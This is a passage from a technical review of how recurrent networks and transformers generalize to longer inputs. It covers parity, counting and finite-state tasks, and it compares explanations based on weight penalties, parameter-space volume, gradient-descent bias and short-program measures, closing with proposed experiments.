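or at zero if this is negative. Here d is the initial distance, N the number of continuations in the data, r the learning speed of the hidden vectors relative to that of the outputs, and s the initial sensitivity of the outputs to the distance. The vectors merge if they start close together and the outputs are sensitive enough. If two strings require different outputs after some continuation, their vectors never merge in the model.

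Small initial weights help because they make the recurrent step shrink distances by a factor G below 1, so two long strings start with very similar vectors. Two strings then merge roughly when C < N · G^(n−m), where C is a constant that depends on the network, m is the length of the shorter string and n is the length of the shortest continuation. Long strings should therefore merge first, and only with enough data.

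The experiments agree with this quite well. All 103,460 pairs that merged required the same outputs after every continuation, and merging began only above a certain string length. Many equivalent states never merged, so the final automaton had far more than the two states it needed. Across different initial weight scales and amounts of training data, every network fitted its training set, but accuracy on strings of 100 symbols jumped from 50% to 100% at a sharp boundary. The training loss does not distinguish networks on one side of that boundary from those on the other. Tanh units and randomly generated finite-state tasks with up to seven states gave similar results.

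"Merged" vectors are close together but not identical, so correctness at every length depends on the remaining differences staying small. The test at 10,000 symbols is strong evidence that they do, but not proof.

### Extrapolation in linear recurrent networks

Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation*, proved a result about training a linear recurrent network with gradient descent. The network reads numbers, updates its state by s(new) = A · s(old) + B · x, and outputs C · s. The correct output is the latest input times a constant w, so the network has to ignore all earlier inputs. This task involves neither counting nor a finite set of states. An input from i steps ago contributes to the output with weight C·A^i·B. An exact network has CB = w and C·A^i·B = 0 for every i ≥ 1, but training on strings of length k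 only tests these weights up to i = k − 1.

If k is larger than the number of hidden units d, zero training loss guarantees correct outputs on longer strings too, because every higher power of A is a linear combination of the powers already tested. If k is at most d, a network can reach zero loss and still fail on longer strings. For example, A can pass each input around a ring of d places, so that it reappears in the output d steps later, after every training string has ended.

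Cohen-Karlik and colleagues prove that gradient descent avoids such solutions under certain conditions. They assume unlimited data, a positive w, training strings of at least three symbols, and a symmetric start, where A is symmetric and B is the transpose of C. Gradient steps preserve this symmetry. At zero loss, C·A²·B = 0. The symmetry makes C·A²·B a sum of squares, one for each eigenvalue of A, so every term must be zero. The weights on all earlier inputs are then also zero.

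The theorem requires a loss of exactly zero. In the paper's symmetric example, A has an eigenvalue of 2 and the input reaches that part of the state only weakly. If the weight there starts at 10^−6, the loss on strings of three inputs is about 10^−11, but the input from 30 steps ago has a weight of more than 1,000. In practice, training seems to avoid this. Linear networks, LSTMs and GRUs with 30 units, trained on strings of length 5 from ordinary random weights, extrapolated well up to length 15, including on a task that required some memory.

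A follow-up, *Learning Low Dimensional State Spaces with Overparameterized Recurrent Neural Nets* (2022), extends the theory to data from linear networks with a small hidden state. Earlier work had suggested that gradient descent favours short memory, but the follow-up finds that it favours a small state when the two conflict.

### Changing the loss within the standard family

The counting studies use different losses, which could affect how well the networks generalize. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* compares several losses on the 18 languages of FLaRe. The basic loss is the cross-entropy for classifying each string as inside or outside the language, so training includes strings outside the language. The researchers also tried adding the usual next-symbol loss, a next-set loss, or both. The next-set loss trains the network to predict which symbols could legally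 come next at each position, which also gives it information about strings outside the sample.

No loss was always best. Accept-or-reject training alone most often gave the highest mean accuracy, followed by accept-or-reject training with the next-set loss added. Combinations that included next-symbol prediction did so least often. The next-set loss was crucial for the simple recurrent network on Even Pairs, the strings whose first and last symbols match. The network has to retain the first symbol until the end, and with only an accept-or-reject label for each string, the gradient starts only at the last step. Next-symbol prediction lowered the LSTM's accuracy on parity.

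The table shows percent accuracy on strings of up to 500 symbols, after training on strings of up to 40. The figure before the slash is the mean of ten runs with the loss that did best on the test. The figure after the slash is the best of 40 runs that used validation strings of up to 80 symbols.

| Language | Memory needed | Simple RNN | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | finite | 71 / 100 | 90 / 100 | 56 / 60 |
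| Modular arithmetic | finite | 100 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 69 / 88 |
| Even Pairs | finite | 60 / 100 | 83 / 100 | 99 / 100 |
| Cycle Navigation | finite | 93 / 93 | 90 / 93 | 84 / 93 |
| Majority (more 1s than 0s) | a count | 90 / 95 | 95 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Marked Reversal (a string, a marker, its reverse) | a stack | 70 / 95 | 74 / 95 | 64 / 87 |

Supervision at every step of a procedure is stronger still. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) describes recurrent controllers that learn binary addition by imitating an expert's actions on 25 worked examples with operands of up to three digits. Over a million updates, performance on structured problems could keep improving after results on random problems had stopped changing, so a network can score perfectly on random tests before it has learned the procedure. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports perfect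 accuracy on long arithmetic problems, as far as the researchers could test.

### Why a few states are easier than a count

A plausible explanation for the difference between parity and counting is how small errors in the hidden state accumulate. Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by a factor ρ and adds a new error of at most η. If ρ is below 1, the total never exceeds η/(1 − ρ), which is 0.02 at any length for η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5. A parity network can work this way because it needs only two well-separated groups of states, and each step can pull a slightly wrong state back toward its group. A linear or ReLU counter needs ρ = 1, because a smaller factor would also shrink the count, so errors in the same direction keep adding up.

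Small changes to the weights of exact parity networks of this kind leave them exact, so these networks fill a region of weight space that training can reach. The exact linear counters have U = 1 and a = −b, and almost any change to these weights makes them inexact. Training is therefore very unlikely to find an exact counter unless the loss has its minimum there.

Exact LSTM counters fill a region of weight space, because any input above about 17 saturates a gate, but this region is far from the usual starting weights. If the loss stayed equally sensitive to the forget gate, plain gradient descent would increase the gate's bias only logarithmically with training time. Raising the bias from 7 to 17 would take about 22,000 times as long as raising it to 7. This estimate doesn't apply to Adam, which compensates for small gradients, but the LSTMs in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of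 Counting Behavior in RNNs* were trained with Adam, and their gates still rarely saturated.

The merging mechanism might even work against counting. Suppose a network trains on every string of up to 10 symbols and has to accept only a^n b^n. After six or seven a's, no continuation within the limit leads to acceptance. The model of van Rossem and Saxe would allow the two resulting states to merge into one that means "too many a's", and the network would then reject a^6 b^6. No experiment seems to have tested this prediction. The LSTMs of Weiss and colleagues did not behave this way, since they kept a running count and generalized well past their training lengths.

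Error tolerance makes an exact finite-state solution easier to reach, but it doesn't ensure that training finds one. Many runs failed on parity. *Length Generalization with Log-Depth Recurrent Units* (2026) reports 100% for LSTMs on parity but only 60% on Cycle Navigation, where the task is to find the final position after a series of moves around a ring of five places. Simple recurrent networks scored 100% on both, but only 77% on Even Pairs. Perhaps the LSTM keeps an unbounded count of the moves and cannot reliably reduce it to one of five positions, but this is a guess.

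Networks can also drift on a task that doesn't require counting. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (2026) examines recurrent networks that imitate a graph search step by step but, late in a long run, declare nodes reached too early. None of the six failing networks tested was counting steps. In three, the hidden state drifted under unusual inputs, and the behaviour of the other three fell between drifting and counting.

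The best LSTM's 100% score on Majority, a language that requires a count, is weak evidence of exact counting because the test hardly requires it. The number of 1s in a correct string is equally likely to be anywhere from just over half the string to all of it, so most correct strings pass by a wide margin. If the LSTM's steps up and down differed by 0.2%, as estimated for the LSTM of Weiss and colleagues, its counter would be off by only half a count after 250 pairs, the length of the longest test string. The LSTM could therefore score 100% with a counter that would fail at a few thousand symbols.

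A standard loss can also single out the exact weights for counting. If a linear unit were trained with squared error to output the count itself, strings of two symbols would be enough. The output would have to weight both symbols equally, which is only possible if U = 1. The exact weights would then be the only ones with zero loss, whereas many other weights also classify the training strings correctly.

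The explanation also relies on comparing studies that differ in more than the task. Van Rossem and Saxe trained networks with 100 units from small weights on every short string, while the counting studies trained networks with one to ten units on samples. Van Rossem and Saxe also inferred the merging from distances between hidden vectors, without disturbing a state and checking whether the error died out. A direct test would be to train the same network from small weights on all short strings of a counting language, then measure how it responds when its state is disturbed.

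## What the results imply for simplicity-bias explanations

Simplicity-bias explanations of generalization are claims about which weights training reaches when many settings fit the data equally well, whereas most of the evidence on exact networks concerns the score that an objective gives to a set of weights. These explanations differ in what selects the weights and in what counts as simple. As before, figures without a named source are new calculations.

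### Weight penalties do not measure simplicity

The results most clearly contradict the idea that an L1 or L2 penalty measures simplicity. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* lists weight size among the common stand-ins for complexity, but it is a poor one for networks that count. The hand-built LSTM with a forget-gate bias of 7 miscounts from about n = 26, yet its penalty is smaller than that of the same network with a bias of 127, which counts exactly. The published loss tables add little evidence because their penalties were far too strong, but the comparison between the two networks holds for a penalty of any strength.

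More data would not help. Suppose a ReLU unit must accept or reject every bracket string up to some length. Whatever that length, a unit whose weight U on its own previous value is slightly below 1 also classifies every string correctly. So for every exact unit, some inexact unit fits the same data with smaller weights.

Description length behaves differently because only finitely many networks have a code of, say, 139 bits or fewer. Each inexact network among them gives a wrong answer on some string. Once the training set contains such a string for each of them, the shortest network that makes no mistakes on the training set is exact. The argument requires every string to count fully, however rare it is. When rare strings barely affect the loss, a shorter inexact network can still score better than the exact one, as the LSTM with a bias of 7 does.

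These results concern explicit objectives. A preference for simple functions could still come from the architecture or from gradient descent, even without a penalty in the objective.

### Simple functions fill more of the weight space

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, locate the preference in the architecture. Many settings of the weights produce the same function. If one draws the weights at random, each function f therefore turns up with some probability P(f), which is its share of the weight space. Drawing on algorithmic information theory, they argue that

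P(f) ≤ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) estimates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. They also assume that gradient training samples the weights that fit the data roughly evenly. If so, training will usually end at a function with a large share, and such functions are simple.

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven binary inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. It has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions. They drew up to ten billion sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. They measured complexity with a Lempel–Ziv score, which is low when the list of 128 outputs compresses well. The common functions all had low scores. On the curve they fitted, the most common function appears in about one draw in 89, while an average function would appear in one in 3 × 10^38.

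This experiment could not show that the bias causes good generalization, because changing the bias of a ReLU network is difficult. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, avoided this problem by using tanh networks, whose bias weakens as the random initial weights get larger. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picked one of them at random would do no better than guessing. Networks with small initial weights (standard deviation 1) generalized well on simple target functions, while networks with large ones (standard deviation 8) did much worse on the same targets. Neither kind did well on very complex targets.

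Mingard and colleagues explain the difference by the number of functions with complexity K, which grows as 2^K. In the networks with small initial weights, the probability of a single function falls as 2^−K, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any complexity. In the networks with large initial weights, the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average one, but complex functions are so numerous that a random network almost always computes one, and training did not overcome this.

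The experiment is good evidence that the architecture and the initial weights favour simple functions. It is less informative about exact solutions, because the strongly biased networks most often ended at a function simpler than the target, which suggests that the bias can be too strong. The functions are also defined on a fixed list of 128 inputs, so the experiment has no equivalent of testing on longer strings.

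The formal guarantee has the same gap. For a learner that samples evenly from the weights that fit m examples, the average error rate ε on fresh examples satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1),

where P(U) is the probability that a random network fits all m examples. If one random network in a million fits 10,000 examples, the error rate is at most 0.28% with 99% confidence. Under the 0.7/0.3 grammar, that would allow a network to fail on every string with 17 or more a's.

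### An exact counter fills almost none of the weight space

The following argument is new and does not come from any of the studies. One can apply the volume account to counting by comparing the functions that networks compute on strings with up to N a's as N grows. In this comparison, short description and large volume favour different networks.

Take the linear counting unit, with a step of 1 for an a, a step of −(1 + δ) for a b, and U = 1 + ε. The output layer treats anything below ½ as zero. After n a's and n b's, the unit should hold 0. For small deviations it holds about

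εn² − δn.

The unit finds the end of every string up to N if this quantity stays between −½ and ½ for every n up to N. With δ measured in units of 1/N and ε in units of 1/N², the permitted region is the same for every N, so its area in the original units is about 3.9/N³.

Each doubling of N divides the region's volume by eight. Of the weights that are right up to n = 21, Lan and colleagues' longest training string, about one in 108,000 is also right up to n = 1,000. Only the line δ = ε = 0 is right at every length, and a line has no volume. A code based on volume therefore needs three more bits for each doubling of the length, without limit. The fraction code writes U = 1 in 7 bits, which is enough for every length.

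This is consistent with the inequality of Valle Pérez and colleagues, which limits how common a complex function can be but allows a simple one to be rare.

To the same approximation, however, no single wrong pattern fills more of the weight space than the exact one. For each n up to N, a pattern of answers requires εn² − δn to lie in an interval one unit wide. The region where all these conditions hold is largest when the intervals share a centre, as they do for the exact pattern. The exact counter is rare overall because there are so many wrong patterns, which is also why the networks with large initial weights in the Boolean experiment generalized badly.

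If gradient training sampled uniformly from the weights that fit strings up to some n, the chance of being correct up to a longer N would be (n/N)³, and half of the trained units would fail before 1.26 times the training length. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM on a^n b^n strings up to n = 100, and it was correct up to n = 256. Uniform sampling would do this well about once in 17 attempts. But this was a single LSTM with ten units, so the comparison is only suggestive.

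The size of the disadvantage depends on the task and the architecture. Exact parity networks and exact LSTM counters, unlike exact linear ones, fill a region of weight space. For LSTMs, that region requires gate inputs above about 17. If the initial weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, a given bias exceeds 17 in about four of 10^65 draws. With much larger initial weights, exact counting would be much less rare. How much of weight space a function fills therefore depends on how the weights are drawn.

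### A preference in gradient descent itself

A separate claim is that the dynamics of gradient descent select simple solutions among those that fit the data. Valle Pérez and colleagues doubt that this is the main source of generalization, because networks trained by other methods, including some without gradients, also generalize. Mingard and colleagues find that, to a first approximation, gradient training reaches the same functions as randomly sampling weights that fit the data. They allow that the optimizer may add further biases, and suspect that these matter a lot in large language models.

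Studies measure simplicity differently. In the linear recurrent networks of Cohen-Karlik and colleagues, the simple solution forgets earlier inputs, and in the parity networks of van Rossem and Saxe it has few distinct states. Both studies give evidence that training can pick out a solution that works on longer strings. But a preference for small weights would work against LSTM counters. A forget-gate bias of 7 is enough to classify every string up to n = 21, so under such a preference nothing would push gradient descent to saturate the gate.

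Abudy and colleagues have a general reply to claims of this kind. Cross-entropy is not convex, so gradient descent does not fully minimize it. They argue that fully minimizing it would produce a completely overfitted network. Gradient training may therefore succeed because it stops short of a bad optimum, but "taking the wrong objective and only partially minimizing it", they write, "cannot make it right".

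That is fair as a point about objectives, but a trained network depends on both the objective and the search. If the search reliably stops at networks that generalize, that still needs explaining, and a simplicity bias in the search is one possible explanation. Many of the LSTM runs used early stopping, which deliberately imposes a bias of this kind.

The reply also doesn't fit every success. In van Rossem and Saxe's parity experiment, the networks that generalized had reduced the training loss to zero. The exact network is a global minimum of the loss on parity, so full optimization does not rule it out. The networks in the Boolean experiment also made no mistakes on their training sets, but each run stopped as soon as this happened, so the loss could have fallen further.

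The reply also has a drawback. If gradient descent does not come close to minimizing its objective, then showing that the exact network is not the minimum does not explain why training fails to find that network. For a^n b^n, the unpenalized loss of an exact LSTM differs from that of a trained one by a few bits over the whole training set. Such a small difference would hardly affect a search that stops far short of the minimum.

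### Short programs in a language made for transformers

The remaining two accounts are specific to transformers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) measures simplicity by the length of a program in RASP-L, a restricted programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. Programs can transform every symbol separately, combine positions as an attention head would, and compare positions or step to the next one. They cannot loop, and every variable is a whole number that fits in 8 bits.

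Their conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if

1. one transformer can solve the task at all lengths,
2. a simple RASP-L program describes that solution, and
3. the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and fails elsewhere.

"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?" proposes, as a possible mechanism for length generalization, that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set. This is the MDL principle with a different code and without the term that penalizes imperfect fit.

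The researchers trained transformers from scratch on seven tasks. Four have simple RASP-L programs: listing the numbers between two endpoints, finding the most frequent symbol, copying a sequence without repeats, and sorting. On all four, the networks generalized well beyond their training lengths. For example, after training on number lists of up to 50 symbols, they were almost always right on lists of 100. The researchers found no simple program for the other three tasks, which are addition, parity and copying a sequence with repeats. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance on inputs only five symbols longer than those in training.

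Zhou and colleagues' experiments that changed a task are more convincing, because the researchers had to predict the result. Writing the digits of a sum in reverse order, with markers for their positions, shortens the program the task requires. With this change, most networks added 50-digit numbers correctly after training on more than 40 digits, even when a carry ran through the whole sum. For parity, the networks wrote down the running result at each 1, so that no step needed a loop. Most runs were right on 50 symbols after training on more than 35. The researchers also lengthened the required program for finding the most frequent symbol by adding unhelpful intermediate steps, and performance fell.

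These results do not conflict with the failures of exact counters, because the conjecture is about approximate generalization. Zhou and colleagues did not expect or find perfect accuracy at all lengths, and they mention noisy optimization, continuous weights and limited precision as likely reasons. A counter that leaks slightly could still pass tests like theirs, which always stop at some length (150 symbols for the number lists). Their evidence supports a preference for the right kind of rule, but it gives much less information about whether the network carries out that rule exactly.

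The idea that transformers easily learn the algorithms they can represent simply does not extend to the parity transformer of Shaw et al. RASP-L has no loops because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers. Parity does have a short program for a transformer with enough layers that share their weights, but training from random weights did not find it.

Zhou and colleagues also give an example in which program length correctly predicts behaviour on new inputs, while another popular measure of simplicity, the degree of the polynomial that fits the data, predicts the wrong behaviour. So even for one architecture, which function counts as the simplest that fits the data depends on the measure of simplicity.

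### A learner that minimizes a complexity penalty

Instead of studying trained networks, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove a theorem about an idealized learner. For each n, this learner receives the correct outputs for every input of up to n/2 symbols. Among the transformers that reproduce all of them and can read n symbols, it picks one whose complexity penalty is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The penalty adds up

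- the number of layers and attention heads,
- the number of bits of precision in the weights and attention scores,
- the rank and size of several weight matrices and the size of several vectors, and
- a term for attention that depends only on how far apart two positions are.

The learner's penalty does not depend on the network's width. The theorem concerns functions that a single transformer-like model can compute at all lengths while using positions only in a periodic or local way. For exactly these functions, the penalty stays bounded and, from some n onward, the learner's transformer is correct on all inputs of up to n symbols after training on inputs of up to n/2. The proof works because a bounded penalty leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms, so enough data eliminates the wrong ones.

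That is the same step as in the argument about codes of at most 139 bits, and it explains how a penalty partly based on weight size can succeed here. The penalty counts bits of precision, so a matrix full of values like 0.99837 increases it. The learner also has to fit every input exactly, so it cannot accept a rare mistake to get smaller weights. Musat's result relating weight penalties to program length similarly avoids leaky weights by allowing only multiples of a fixed step. An L2 penalty on continuous weights neither penalizes precision nor requires an exact fit.

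The theorem does not specify how large n has to be. Huang and colleagues identify functions covered by their theorem using an extension of C-RASP, a logical language. Zetzsche and colleagues report that later work showed the required length cannot be computed in general for C-RASP. Because the guarantee holds only from some unknown length onward, it is compatible with any finite set of failures.

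No one trains transformers with this penalty either. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the positional term is not part of ordinary training, but argue that ordinary random initial weights keep it small when the network is wide. Like the volume account, theirs traces part of the simplicity bias to the starting weights. In their experiments, the theory predicts fairly well which tasks transformers extend to longer inputs, but this doesn't establish that training minimizes anything like the penalty.

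### Choosing between two grammars

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, a study of artificial English and German, offers the best evidence that ordinary training can favour solutions with shorter descriptions without an explicit term for description length. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on data that two rules explain equally well. In one task, the network turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. For "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", moving the first auxiliary and moving the main clause's auxiliary both give the right answer. The two rules give different answers for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", and the training data included no questions for sentences of that type.

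Across five tasks, transformers trained to predict every next word consistently learned the rule based on sentence structure. Those trained on the other four objectives, which included producing only the answer and classifying the whole sentence, often did not. This difference is hard to explain by architecture alone, because the same kind of network generalizes differently when the loss covers different words.

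To find out why, Ahuja and colleagues wrote hierarchical and left-to-right grammars for a simplified subject-verb agreement task. They then calculated each grammar's posterior probability, which combines a prior that favours simple grammars with the probability the grammar gives to the data. The negative logarithm of the posterior is |H| + |D:H| plus a constant, so the grammar with the higher posterior has the shorter total description. The transformers generalized hierarchically when the hierarchical grammar had the shorter total, but not in a case where the left-to-right grammar had the shorter total.

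This counts against the view that a network will follow the shorter description only if the objective contains a term that favours it. But the evidence is a correlation across a handful of datasets, and the comparison depends on the researchers' prior and on the grammars they wrote. By removing attention heads, Ahuja and colleagues also found parts of the same network that followed the hierarchical rule and parts that followed the linear one, and both persisted throughout training.

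The test is also easier than exact counting in one respect, because a network can pass with a slightly imprecise version of the right rule. It only has to choose between two rules that give different answers on short sentences. A counter with U = 0.999 also follows the right rule, and fails only because its errors accumulate. The evidence for simplicity bias mostly concerns which rule a network learns, while the drifting counters have roughly learned the right rule, but not precisely enough. A training method can therefore favour the simpler rule and still learn it imprecisely.

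Even a strong preference for short descriptions can select the wrong rule. In some of the experiments in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, the answer to an inner subproblem equalled the final answer throughout the training data. A transformer that could see the whole record learned to copy the inner answer, and its accuracy collapsed on records only modestly longer than those in training. Zhou and colleagues' third condition, that the data must rule out shorter programs, addresses the same risk.

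### Experiments that would separate the accounts

A small experiment on a counter with three weights could distinguish the volume account from the optimizer account. One would draw random weights for a linear unit, keep those that are right on a^n b^n up to n = 21, and record where each first fails. With weights of standard deviation 1 and a readout halfway between zero and one step, roughly one draw in 100,000 would pass, so a computer could easily collect thousands. If volume decides the outcome, units trained by gradient descent on the same strings should fail at about the same lengths, half of them by n = 26. If they typically last much longer, gradient descent adds a bias toward accurate counting that volume doesn't explain. If they fail sooner, it adds a bias in the opposite direction.

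The same comparison would be informative for parity, where van Rossem and Saxe found that success depends on the scale of the initial weights. Randomly sampling networks at each scale would show whether generalizing networks are already common among those that fit the training data, or whether states must merge during training to produce them. Naive sampling is infeasible for a recurrent network with 100 units, but it may work for one with two or three.

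Other predictions separate the transformer accounts:

| Experiment | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Keep a task with a simple RASP-L program, but choose initial weights that make attention between distant positions large | If the penalty of Huang and colleagues describes training, length generalization should get worse. Program length alone predicts no change. |
| Add sentence types one at a time until the left-to-right grammar becomes the shorter account, keeping the network and training fixed | If training follows description length, its choice of rule should switch at about the same point. |
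| Train a transformer with shared layers on parity, from many initial scales and with several optimizers | If a short description in the architecture's terms is enough, some ordinary setting should succeed on longer strings. |
| Train the same small LSTM with and without a weak weight penalty that exempts the biases | If small weights are what gradient descent prefers, both versions should leave the forget gates unsaturated. |

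The last of these would need penalties far below those in the published runs. It would also need direct measurements of the gates, because the training loss hardly reflects how saturated they are.
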